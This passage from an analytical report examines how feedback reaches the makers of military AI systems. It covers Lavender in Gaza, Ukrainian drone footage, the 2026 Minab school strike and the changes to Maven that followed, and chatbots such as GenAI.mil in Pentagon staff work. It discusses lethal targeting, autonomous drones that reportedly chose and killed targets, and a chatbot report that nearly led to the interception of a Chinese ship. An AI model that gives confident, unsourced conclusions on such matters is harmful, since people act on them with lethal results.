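Later coverage has added less evidence than its volume suggests. The Guardian's report, reposted in Ednews' *Interesting revelation*, used the testimony of the same six officers, so it does not independently confirm the account. Dawn's *US looking at report that Israel used AI to identify bombing targets* reports that White House spokesman John Kirby said in April 2024 that the United States had not verified the account. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* says the group sent the Israeli army detailed questions in May 2024 and received no reply. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems.

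The scale of target production is less disputed. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis on an international law blog, notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets in large numbers. The claims that reviews were short and that post-strike checks were abandoned still rest on anonymous testimony.

That testimony deserves some weight because the officers had first-hand experience and didn't all condemn the system. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But one officer said the army would accept killing 15 civilians with each junior suspect, and another said 20. One also said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while others dated the approval of Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war. Witnesses in different units often disagree in this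 way, but the dates affect any estimate of how many strikes followed from the unchecked lists.

### How Ukrainian footage reaches developers

Ukraine collects evidence about its drones on a far larger scale. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air and record many terabytes of video every day. Some of this footage trains the models that detect ground and air targets in Delta, the country's best-known battle management network. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the collection held millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights.

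The footage shows reactions that developers would struggle to stage. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* mentions soldiers jumping and drivers swerving to avoid a drone. New flights also record changes in Russian equipment and in the landscape, so the training images need not be years out of date.

The ministry has opened this material to companies in stages. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how military authorities select relevant data and let companies train models inside a protected military environment. Allies were already interested in the material by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*. On 12 March, Fedorov announced that they could use it too, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*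 (2026). RBC-Ukraine reports that the new platform gives developers labelled photographs and video, which the ministry keeps updating, and lets them train models without direct access to sensitive databases.

Developers told Euromaidan Press that labelling footage was harder than filming it. A developer for the National Guard who goes by "Walrus" said that good labels mattered far more than the quality of the model. If 9,000 drones each record one hour a day, and a person spends ten seconds labelling one frame from every second of video, a day's footage will take 90,000 hours to label, which is a day's work for more than 11,000 people. Teams therefore have to choose which clips to label, and a team that picks only clear pictures of tanks will leave out the cases the model handled badly.

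Crews can also report faults directly to the people who build the drones. Some developers work for a particular force, as Walrus does, and a hackathon in Kyiv in November 2025 gave engineers 32 battlefield problems to solve. A crew's description of a fault can be as useful as the footage, as one repair shows. Older guidance software locked on to a set of pixels and could lose its target in shadow or behind trees. The developer Yaroslav Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that his newer software still recognises the target as it passes through shadow or trees. As with Maven's flickering boxes in Somalia, more labelled pictures might not have fixed the older software.

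The published figures measure how much footage Ukraine collects, but not how long a crew waits between reporting a fault and receiving new software, so nobody can properly compare Ukraine's repair times with the US Navy's six days or the 18th Airborne Corps's 90-day cycle. Fedorov also has a reason to stress the value of the data. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* that Kyiv is turning the data into strategic leverage with its allies.

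### Why developers keep a person in the decision

Many Ukrainian drones fly the last part of an attack by themselves. The pilot picks a target on the video, and the software keeps steering towards it if jamming cuts the connection. CSIS reports that drones can now recognise a target from an average of one kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres. At 20 metres a second, a drone that locks on at one kilometre can fly the remaining 50 seconds without the pilot. But the pilot then has to identify a target that looks less than a third as wide on the screen as it would at 300 metres.

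A person who had spoken with several branches of the Ukrainian military told GZERO Media that those branches do not let drones choose their own targets because there are still far too many mistakes and false positives. Even a low error rate for each object can create a high risk of a false alarm over a whole flight. If a drone passes 50 harmless objects before reaching a real target and has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking each one for a target, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. With an error rate of 0.2 per cent, the chance would still be nearly 10 per cent.

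Camouflage and decoys make recognition harder, and the enemy deliberately changes them. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research group, says that fully automatic recognition of decoys "remains out of reach" and that people are still decisive. CSIS is more optimistic and says AI software can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. Both can be true of different decoys, since a thermal sensor may expose a cold inflatable tank but miss a dummy with a heater inside. Developers who sell such software have an interest in the optimistic view, and success against existing decoys is weak evidence that the software will recognise new ones.

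The reluctance is not universal. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy's claim that ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications, chose their own targets and killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ukraine has not confirmed the claim and officially does not field such weapons. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a Russian drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three people.

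When a drone works without an operator, its makers can lose a source of feedback. Small Wars Journal notes that drones working without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian specialists examined the wreckage of a drone. If it was sending nothing back, they may have learned more about how it failed than its makers did.

### How soon the user learns the truth

The two wars differ most in what happens after the user accepts an output. The first two rows of the table below are based on the Israeli officers' account, which the army disputes.

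| User | When the user learns something | What the user learns | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer of a junior suspect | When the air force reports back | Whether the building was destroyed | Who died, and whether the suspect was a militant |
| Reviewer of a senior suspect | After a post-strike check | Whether the suspect died | Civilian deaths that the check missed |
| Drone crew with working video | Within seconds | Whether the drone stayed on its target | Whether the target was a decoy, or who was in a vehicle |
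| Drone crew that has lost its video | When another drone or a patrol looks, if one does | Whether there is damage at the site | Why the drone missed |

The drone crew learns about faults much sooner, but mainly faults in guidance. If the drone swerves into a tree, the crew has a dated recording of the fault and doesn't have to rely on anyone's judgment. Identification is harder to judge, even from good video. The Snake Island Institute describes Russian footage of a strike drone hitting a decoy M777 howitzer. A crew that believed the gun was real would record a success, and a developer could then add the image to the training data with the label "howitzer". To correct the label, someone would have to inspect the wreck or notice from other sensors that the gun had never fired.

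Video also tends to be missing from the flights that went badly. Suppose 100 drones attack. Sixty keep their video to the end, and 50 of those hit the target. Jamming cuts the connection to the other 40, and ten of those hit. The success rate is 83 per cent among flights with complete video but 60 per cent overall. This problem is related to verification bias, and a manufacturer could publish the higher figure without falsifying any data. A unit can reduce the problem by counting every launch and sending a second drone to inspect a sample of the sites where the video failed.

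A camera cannot do the same for a suspect list, because membership of an armed group may not be visible at the site of a strike. The person who could best dispute the label may also be dead. Each time the army changed the threshold, it could have drawn a new random sample and given it to analysts who did not know the scores. At four hours a name, checking 200 people would take 800 hours, or a week's work for 20 analysts. The analysts would still sometimes be wrong, but before bombing the houses, the army would have had an error rate for the list it was using.

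## The Minab school strike and the changes to Maven, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, a town in the south of the country. The building had once been part of a naval base, and the US military's target database still listed it as a military site. An American analyst had noticed the change about seven years before the strike, but the correction never reached the database. The Israeli officers who approved names from Lavender, by contrast, had little chance of learning which ones were wrong.

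### How a naval building became a school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and the walls turned blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, dates the dividing wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to no later than early 2016, and identifies a play area visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school also had a website, according to the Reuters report *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, published in The Business Standard.

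In 2019 an analyst used a digital intelligence tool to flag changes at the site. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, the tool had no link to the official target database, so the people who prepared targets never saw the note. An anonymous US official gave the Associated Press a similar account in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), but said that the analyst had identified the building as a school. If so, the note was grounds for removing the site from the target list, not just for checking it again.

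Staff reviewed the site several times after that and left the entry unchanged. Repeated reviews can make an entry look well established, but they add little evidence unless each reviewer starts afresh, as is also true when a second person reviews a model's labels.

The Decoder also cites a report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there. Newer imagery would have helped, but someone could have found the mistake by comparing the old imagery with images from before 2013.

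### The old database and its late replacement

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which produces intelligence for the US armed forces, keeps the official record of potential targets abroad. Its main system, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Each location has its own number, and one organisation is responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process said in The Philadelphia Inquirer that the organisation responsible for the Minab entry was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. Since even this person was unsure, an analyst elsewhere may not have known where to send a correction.

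The DIA is replacing MIDB with a more automated system called the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but the move is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, and in the mid-2010s some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. MARS could carry a note like the analyst's from one system to another if engineers connect them, but someone would still have to decide whether the note should take precedence over the existing entry.

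Exactly how MIDB recorded the school is unknown. The pseudonymous blogger dolos suggests in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* that the whole compound had a single number, and that an old war plan had placed an aim point on the building before it became a school. This is conjecture, but it would explain how reviewers could keep approving the entry. A reviewer who checked whether there was still a naval base at Minab would correctly conclude that there was, even though the entry would be wrong about one building in the compound.

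Neglect of target records is an old problem. In 1999 the CIA wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting air strike killed three people. George Tenet, the CIA director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin". The New York Times, which compares the Minab strike with the one in Belgrade, adds that Iran's navy had not been among the DIA's top priorities. An entry for a small naval base was therefore likely to become outdated.

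### The strike and its victims

After bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, the school's staff called parents and asked them to collect their children. Accounts differ on when the missiles hit. The provincial governor said about 10:45, but a father told the Washington Post he had reached the school around 11:20 and was waiting at the door when the attack began. A teacher who survived put the first explosion at around 11:16. Airwars (2026) says at least two missiles hit the school and a neighbouring pharmacy, while some other accounts give three.

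Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name. Of these, 123 were children, none older than 13, and 34 were adults, most of them school staff. Airwars gives a range of 157 to 168 deaths and 95 to 111 injuries. Its researchers reached the minimum death toll by comparing dozens of sources, reconstructing family trees and looking for independent evidence of people named by Iranian officials. Part of the Airwars entry still lists an earlier minimum of 152, from before researchers had confirmed the remaining names.

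Iran's figures have varied more. State media reported 168 deaths soon after the strike, and some early reports put the toll at 175 or more. In April the county prosecutor lowered the official count to 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child. That is close to Airwars' minimum, so the lower end of the range is more credible than the first reports.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Video shows a Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile, hitting the naval base beside the school, and no other country in the war is known to use Tomahawks. In March, people briefed on a preliminary military inquiry told The New York Times that the inquiry had found the United States responsible. President Trump said in late June that he didn't think "it was us".

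### Was there time to check?

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but planners could have selected a building well in advance and had more time than that to check it.

The Israeli military said that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" finding sites and building target lists. Checking recent imagery of 1,000 sites for half an hour each would have taken 500 hours, or about a week's work for 13 analysts. Planners added hundreds of locations in the final weeks, which would have made this checking harder, though it isn't clear whether the school was one of them. The case for speed is much stronger for targets that may move, such as missile launchers.

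Staff could have made the check at several points. When DIA data are old, intelligence officers are expected to update them with images from the NGA, which also built Maven's vision models. According to *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, US doctrine requires current data and a review of all available intelligence. Military lawyers also review targets, but a lawyer whose file describes a naval building has no reason to ask about a school.

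Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone ordered vetting. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017.

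*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a last look that people usually take 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images in detail. This sequence is weak because the software is good at finding small changes that people overlook, but it runs only after a person has noticed something.

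Sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officers bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Neither that article nor CNN's later report identifies the platform as Maven. If the sources are right, users had the kind of information that Patriot crews lacked in 2003, and the officers in charge decided not to act on it.

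The number of other targets that carried the same alert is not public. If the alert appeared on thousands of old entries, officers may have come to ignore it, like a radar alarm that is usually false. But that many alerts would also have been a sign that the whole list needed work before the war.

### Fewer people working on civilian harm

The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose work might have exposed the error. Congress had directed the creation of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in late 2022 to help the military reduce civilian harm. After Pete Hegseth became defence secretary, he sharply reduced the center, which stopped its work updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, according to Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

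An up-to-date no-strike list could have helped because it is a separate record. If one list records a building as a school and another records it as a naval facility, software can find the conflict without analysing images. Former officials said planners would have removed the site as a target if they had known it was a school.

But Bryant also said the list was well known to be out of date during his time at the Pentagon. So the cuts did not create the problem, though they removed people who were trying to fix it. It is impossible to say whether their work would have covered the school in Minab by February 2026.

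### Did AI cause the strike?

Investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. In March, officials initially told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they saw as a common human error in wartime. A week later, Albergotti's sources, mainly former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the analysts who gather intelligence and build target lists.

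In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review gave a longer list of causes: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) relays this report in the newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline goes further than the findings the newsletter describes, which list AI as one of several contributing factors.

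The two accounts can be reconciled. The building had become a school by 2016, a year before Project Maven began, so Maven could not have caused the original error, but it could have affected whether anybody noticed. Officers may have assumed that because the software combines so many sources, it had already compared the label with recent images. Or commanders may have counted on it to replace analysts they no longer had. It is unclear from the published summaries of the review which of these "over-reliance" means, and the two problems would need different remedies.

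Accounts also differ on how the school got onto the day's list. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A former senior defence official had earlier told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on an American target list. Both may be right, since Maven could have recommended it from a list that people had approved years before. Just Security warns that software used in this way can make an old label look like fresh analysis.

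David Petraeus, the retired general in the EconoTimes headline, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is very likely right, because US procedure requires this, but his statement doesn't establish how much the person who approved the target knew about where the recommendation came from.

Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, was part of Maven at the time. Reports differ on what it did there.

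| Account | What Claude did |
|---|---|
| The New York Times, March | Did not directly create targets, but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, from the Washington Post, March | Powered part of Maven, which suggested targets, gave coordinates and ranked them by importance |
| Albergotti, March | Quickly scanned and summarised relevant documents |
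| The Decoder, citing earlier reports | Suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day |

The Decoder's account makes the strongest claim and is the furthest from a first-hand source. It may credit Claude with what the Post attributed to Maven as a whole. The other accounts could describe different uses of the same model, since an officer might ask it to summarise documents and then use the summary to pick out a point of interest. None of the four accounts reports that Claude handled the file on the school. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the Post.

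Much of the case still rests on people whom reporters did not name.

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The school was separate from the base by 2016 | Satellite images that two newspapers analysed |
| At least 157 people died | Names that Airwars collected and compared |
| US missiles hit the school | Video of a Tomahawk next door, images of fragments, Cooper's testimony, and anonymous accounts of the preliminary inquiry |
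| An analyst recorded the change in 2019 | An anonymous official and press reports on the investigation |
| Senior officers bypassed warnings about old data | Anonymous sources who spoke to CNN |
| Over-reliance on AI contributed | Officials who described an unreleased review to Bloomberg |
| Commanders skipped optional vetting | Not established |

Old data is by far the best supported of the causes, because it appears in almost every account, including those that disagree about AI.

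### What changed in Maven

By September, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more open-source intelligence, such as public websites and maps, to show civilian activity near a target. It has also tightened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

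At Minab, these checks could have used the school's website, its entries in Iranian business listings, and Google Earth, which showed the play area. A program that compared the label "naval facility" with any of these sources could have flagged the conflict in seconds. Even if the program had missed the conflict, refreshing the target would have given a person another reason to look at it.

But Maven cannot independently correct the military's authoritative databases. The report gives no reason, though there are some good ones. Each MIDB entry has a responsible organisation, and other commands and systems rely on it. If Maven could rewrite entries, one faulty inference could spread to all those commands and systems. Public information is also easy to manipulate, and an enemy could list an ammunition store as a school. Keeping a person responsible for the official record is sensible, provided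 that the person receives the flag and has to respond to it.

Unless corrections reach MIDB, the new checks could repeat the failure of 2019. An analyst working in Maven might see a flag, agree that a building is now a clinic and drop it from that week's plan. If nobody updates MIDB, the next planner who uses the database will again see the building listed as a military site. The correction would still be outside the database, though in a newer and much better tool. The reported changes do not include a way to send a Maven flag to the organisation responsible for the entry.

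### How useful would more checking be?

The answer depends partly on how often the check raises a false flag. Suppose planners have 1,000 fixed targets, ten of which have become civilian buildings since someone last updated their entries. A check flags nine of the ten, but also 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50 military sites. Analysts then have 59 flags to investigate, of which about 15 per cent are right. At an hour each, finding the nine civilian buildings takes 59 hours, and any commander should be willing to spend that time.

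If the check wrongly flags 30 per cent of the military sites, the analysts have 306 flags to investigate and only 3 per cent of them are right. A commander who is short of targets on the eve of a war would have the same motive to bypass the flags that the officers in CNN's account had. The reports on the new Maven give neither the share of civilian buildings it catches nor the share of military sites it flags by mistake. Testers could measure both by running Maven on old target lists for places where people now know what each building was.

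When the check fails to flag the tenth civilian building, automation bias may lead analysts to treat the missing flag as clearance. The check is most likely to miss buildings without a website or a label on a public map, so it may work worst in poor and rural places.

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people, and that a simple internet search might have prevented the strike. This is a fair argument for adding the search, but a weaker defence of the system the military was using. Maven was already combining intelligence from many sources on the day of the strike, but nobody had set it up to catch this kind of mistake. Albergotti himself notes that the military's AI mostly looked for unknown or moving targets, not for errors in the records of known ones.

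More software checks therefore address one part of what went wrong, by making it more likely that someone will notice an outdated label. They do much less when senior officers choose to ignore a warning. A stricter rule might help more with that, such as blocking a flagged target until a named officer has looked at a recent image and recorded a reason for keeping it. This would take the officer only a few minutes for an obvious military site, and investigators would have a record to examine if the decision proved wrong.

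### The damage assessment that nobody ordered

The US military normally assesses a strike's results in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target and what damage it did. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that staff finished the first two stages on Minab within a week, but that no one had ordered the third by early July.

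The third stage matters for feedback because a strike can succeed in the first two and still be a disaster. If planners believed the building was part of a naval base, a direct hit would count as hitting the intended target. Someone would discover the mistake only by questioning what the building was. A record of physical damage does not show that the building was labelled correctly. The same problem arose in Gaza, where officers often received only a report that a house had been destroyed.

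Three sources told Cohen that such a review almost always followed a noteworthy strike. They said Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews with those involved, so only a handful of officers could see it. American forces were still striking Iran, and the people choosing targets could have used the information.

A US official disputed the criticism, saying that the separate investigation announced in March was meant to replace the third stage. The official said the two could not run together because the investigation had to be independent of every agency with a role in the strike. This is a reasonable concern, since the DIA had supplied the outdated data and would have been reviewing its own work. One of CNN's sources replied that the military could have done both at once.

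Even if the official is right about the order of the reviews, commanders could have acted on the basic facts before a review assigned fault. One source told CNN that officials knew within days that the mistake came from old information. As soon as they learned of the unlinked tool, they could have searched it for notes about other sites still on the target list. It is not clear from the published accounts whether anyone did.

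The sources offered a political explanation for the delay. In 2025 a third-stage DIA assessment had found that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, contradicting President Trump. This angered the White House, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. The sources are anonymous, and their claim that this history influenced the handling of Minab is hard to prove. But analysts who remember the episode have an obvious reason to be careful about reporting bad news.

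### Congress asks how analysts report concerns

The outside investigator gave the findings to Central Command in April, and Central Command kept them for further review. Lawmakers publicly demanded their release on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Some of the pressure came from a Republican, Senator Mike Rounds of the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, who said that Congress had not received enough information. By comparison, after an American strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

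In a letter to Hegseth dated 24 July, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about potential targets, and what procedures exist for reviewing a target once somebody has raised a concern. He also asked why the school had stayed on the list for years, and requested answers by 14 August.

The first two questions concern the central failure. An analyst's accurate note can achieve nothing if no rule requires anyone to read it. A working procedure would send the note to whoever is responsible for the database entry, suspend the target until that person answers, and tell the analyst the result. The analyst in 2019 could then have asked again when the entry did not change. Better software in Maven would not remove the need for such a rule, because the next person to notice a mistake may be using a different tool.

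Legal responsibility is also disputed. Just Security argued that a database error was unlikely to meet the standard of intent for a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, and that a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law was more realistic. Its view depended partly on the lack of evidence that anyone had warned commanders about the wrong label. CNN later described alerts that the data were old, which is not quite the same as a warning that the label was wrong. In September a UN fact-finding mission went further than Just Security and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime through indiscriminate attacks, including the one on the school, which it called clearly identifiable, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

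Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports that concern, because people had reviewed the site several times and many officers would normally have shared responsibility for verifying the target. One more approval at the end would have changed little if the approver had received the same file.

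According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays Bloomberg, Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that the investigation report would not be released until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, although it had been almost finished for months. The Pentagon had still not published it by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike.

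Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies the way the military already works. He thought the biggest risk was "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine made the decision. He also said that armed forces rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm in their AI tools, so they don't get them.

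## Chatbots and agents in military staff work, 2023 to 2026

The wrong label at Minab was in a database entry that any reviewer could look up. When a chatbot answers an officer's question, a mistake may appear only on that officer's screen, and nobody else can see it until the officer copies it into a briefing. Far more people in the US military now have access to chatbots than use Maven, though most of them do office work.

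### From trials to 1.7 million users

Chatbots run on language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting likely next words. In 2023 Palantir demonstrated an assistant that answered an analyst's questions about a battlefield and proposed courses of action, though CSIS notes that the company was still planning these features. Fortune (2024) described a more modest use, in which AI would call in off-duty intelligence analysts to look at something important without disclosing classified details. In June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot on the military's unclassified network, partly to learn how people in the service would use one.

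The Pentagon went much further on 9 December 2025 with GenAI.mil, a platform for its whole workforce that began with a military version of Google's Gemini. A pop-up on office computers read "I want YOU to use AI", and one senior Army official's staff wondered whether hackers had sent it. Hegseth then told everybody in a memo to log in and use AI every day. By the end of August 2026, when the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok, the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about three million, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That number doesn't measure regular use, and an order to log in will produce many accounts whether or not the software is good.

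Staff may use the ChatGPT and Grok versions with sensitive but unclassified information. Much of the work is routine paperwork in areas such as personnel, contracts and supplies.

Training has followed more slowly. In May 2026 the Marine Corps ordered every marine to take a 45-minute online AI course by 31 December, according to *Every Marine AI Warrior* (2026), so some could finish it a year after Hegseth told them to start using AI. Aviation A2Z's *US Air Force Launches AI Training Program for All Airmen* (2026) reports that the Air Force announced basic AI training for every airman the same month. A 45-minute course could do some harm if Horowitz and Kahn's finding about overconfident beginners holds for soldiers.

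There is much less public information about feedback. The military version of ChatGPT keeps its data inside the Pentagon's environment, and OpenAI does not train its models on it. This protects sensitive information, but a user who types "that's wrong" is not improving the next version. Somebody would have to collect such complaints, remove the sensitive parts and pass them on, and Quiroz-Gutierrez describes no such process. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how the tools affected their users. A former senior military official suggested that the rush to deploy them was the reason.

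People use language models inside Maven on classified networks. Maven Threads lets them upload documents and ask questions about them. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that draw on an organisation's own information and tools, and Maven Logic lets people who can't program build and release functions that run on a language model. Palantir has also shown agents answering questions about objects that another company's vision system had detected. An analyst looking at Maven's map sees a box and perhaps a score, but one who reads "three military trucks are moving north" sees no box, and sees a score only if the designers include it in the text.

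### One answer, many claims

Suppose a logistics officer uploads two engineering surveys and asks a chatbot whether 60-tonne tanks can cross a certain bridge. The chatbot recommends crossing and gives the bridge's length, the date of the latest survey, a load limit of 70 tonnes and the length of the detour. But the limit comes from the older survey, which was done before a flood damaged the bridge. The newer survey puts the limit at 40 tonnes. The other three details are correct, and the correct date makes the wrong limit look current.

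An analyst can reject a box with one click, but one click on this answer would reject the right statements along with the wrong ones. Long answers are also likely to contain a mistake even if each claim is fairly reliable. If errors are independent, an answer with 12 claims, each 95 per cent likely to be right, has only a 54 per cent chance of being entirely right (0.95^12).

The officer gets little help from the wording in finding the mistake. A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and a high one may mean only that the phrase is common. If the officer asks how confident it is, a chatbot can print "90 per cent", but testers would have to compare such figures with the facts before anyone could rely on them. Ordinary words such as "likely" can also mislead. A US intelligence directive reserves that word for a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, so a reader may mistake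 it in a chatbot's draft for an analyst's estimate.

Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Suppose users rate 1,000 answers, of which 540 are entirely right, and they notice the error in one flawed answer out of five. They will give 92 thumbs-down and 908 thumbs-up, so the tool will have 91 per cent approval although only 54 per cent of its answers are entirely right. The ratings measure satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with an answer for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Defense One cites a Princeton study in which a popular chatbot's default replies made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Training a model on such approval could make it more agreeable without making it more accurate. Defense One also cites Wharton researchers who found that people relied on an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, so noticing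 an error may not be enough to make users reject the answer.

The source of a claim may also be hidden. The claim may come from an uploaded document, a search or the model's training data, and a link beside a sentence doesn't prove that the linked page supports it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing much less of where the data came from.

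### What a useful correction records

A thumbs-down on the answer about the bridge is as ambiguous as a bare "reject" on a detection. The maintainer needs much more information to find and repair the fault.

| What to record | In the case of the bridge | What the maintainer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question, the earlier conversation and any standing instructions | Ask the same thing again |
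| Sources | Both surveys and the passages that the software retrieved | See whether the model misread the newer survey or never received it |
| Output | The full answer, with the load limit marked as wrong | Keep the correct claims apart from the error |
| Model version | The exact version and its settings | Check whether the current version has the same fault |
| Error | The limit is 40 tonnes, according to the newer survey | Confirm that the officer is right |
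| Consequence | A convoy turned back at the river | Judge the urgency and look for plans that used the wrong limit |

Software can automatically record the prompt, the sources, the full answer and the model version, but the officer has to mark the wrong claim, explain the error and describe its consequence. Without a record of the sources, an engineer could spend weeks retraining the model when the fault was in a search tool that returned an old survey and might have been repaired in an afternoon.

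Checking a repair takes more care with a chatbot than with an image detector, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If a fault appears in 30 per cent of attempts, a maintainer who tests once after a failed repair still has a 70 per cent chance of seeing a good answer. The chance of seeing ten good answers in a row is less than 3 per cent.

These logs would be sensitive, since officers' collected questions reveal much about their plans. Correcting the model also doesn't alert people who have already read the wrong load limit in a briefing, so someone has to find every document that repeats it and tell the readers.

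### The report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September. All four of their anonymous sources said the military had made plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

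*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the most detailed summary of how the analyst used AI. The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and produced the false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, which did not comment.

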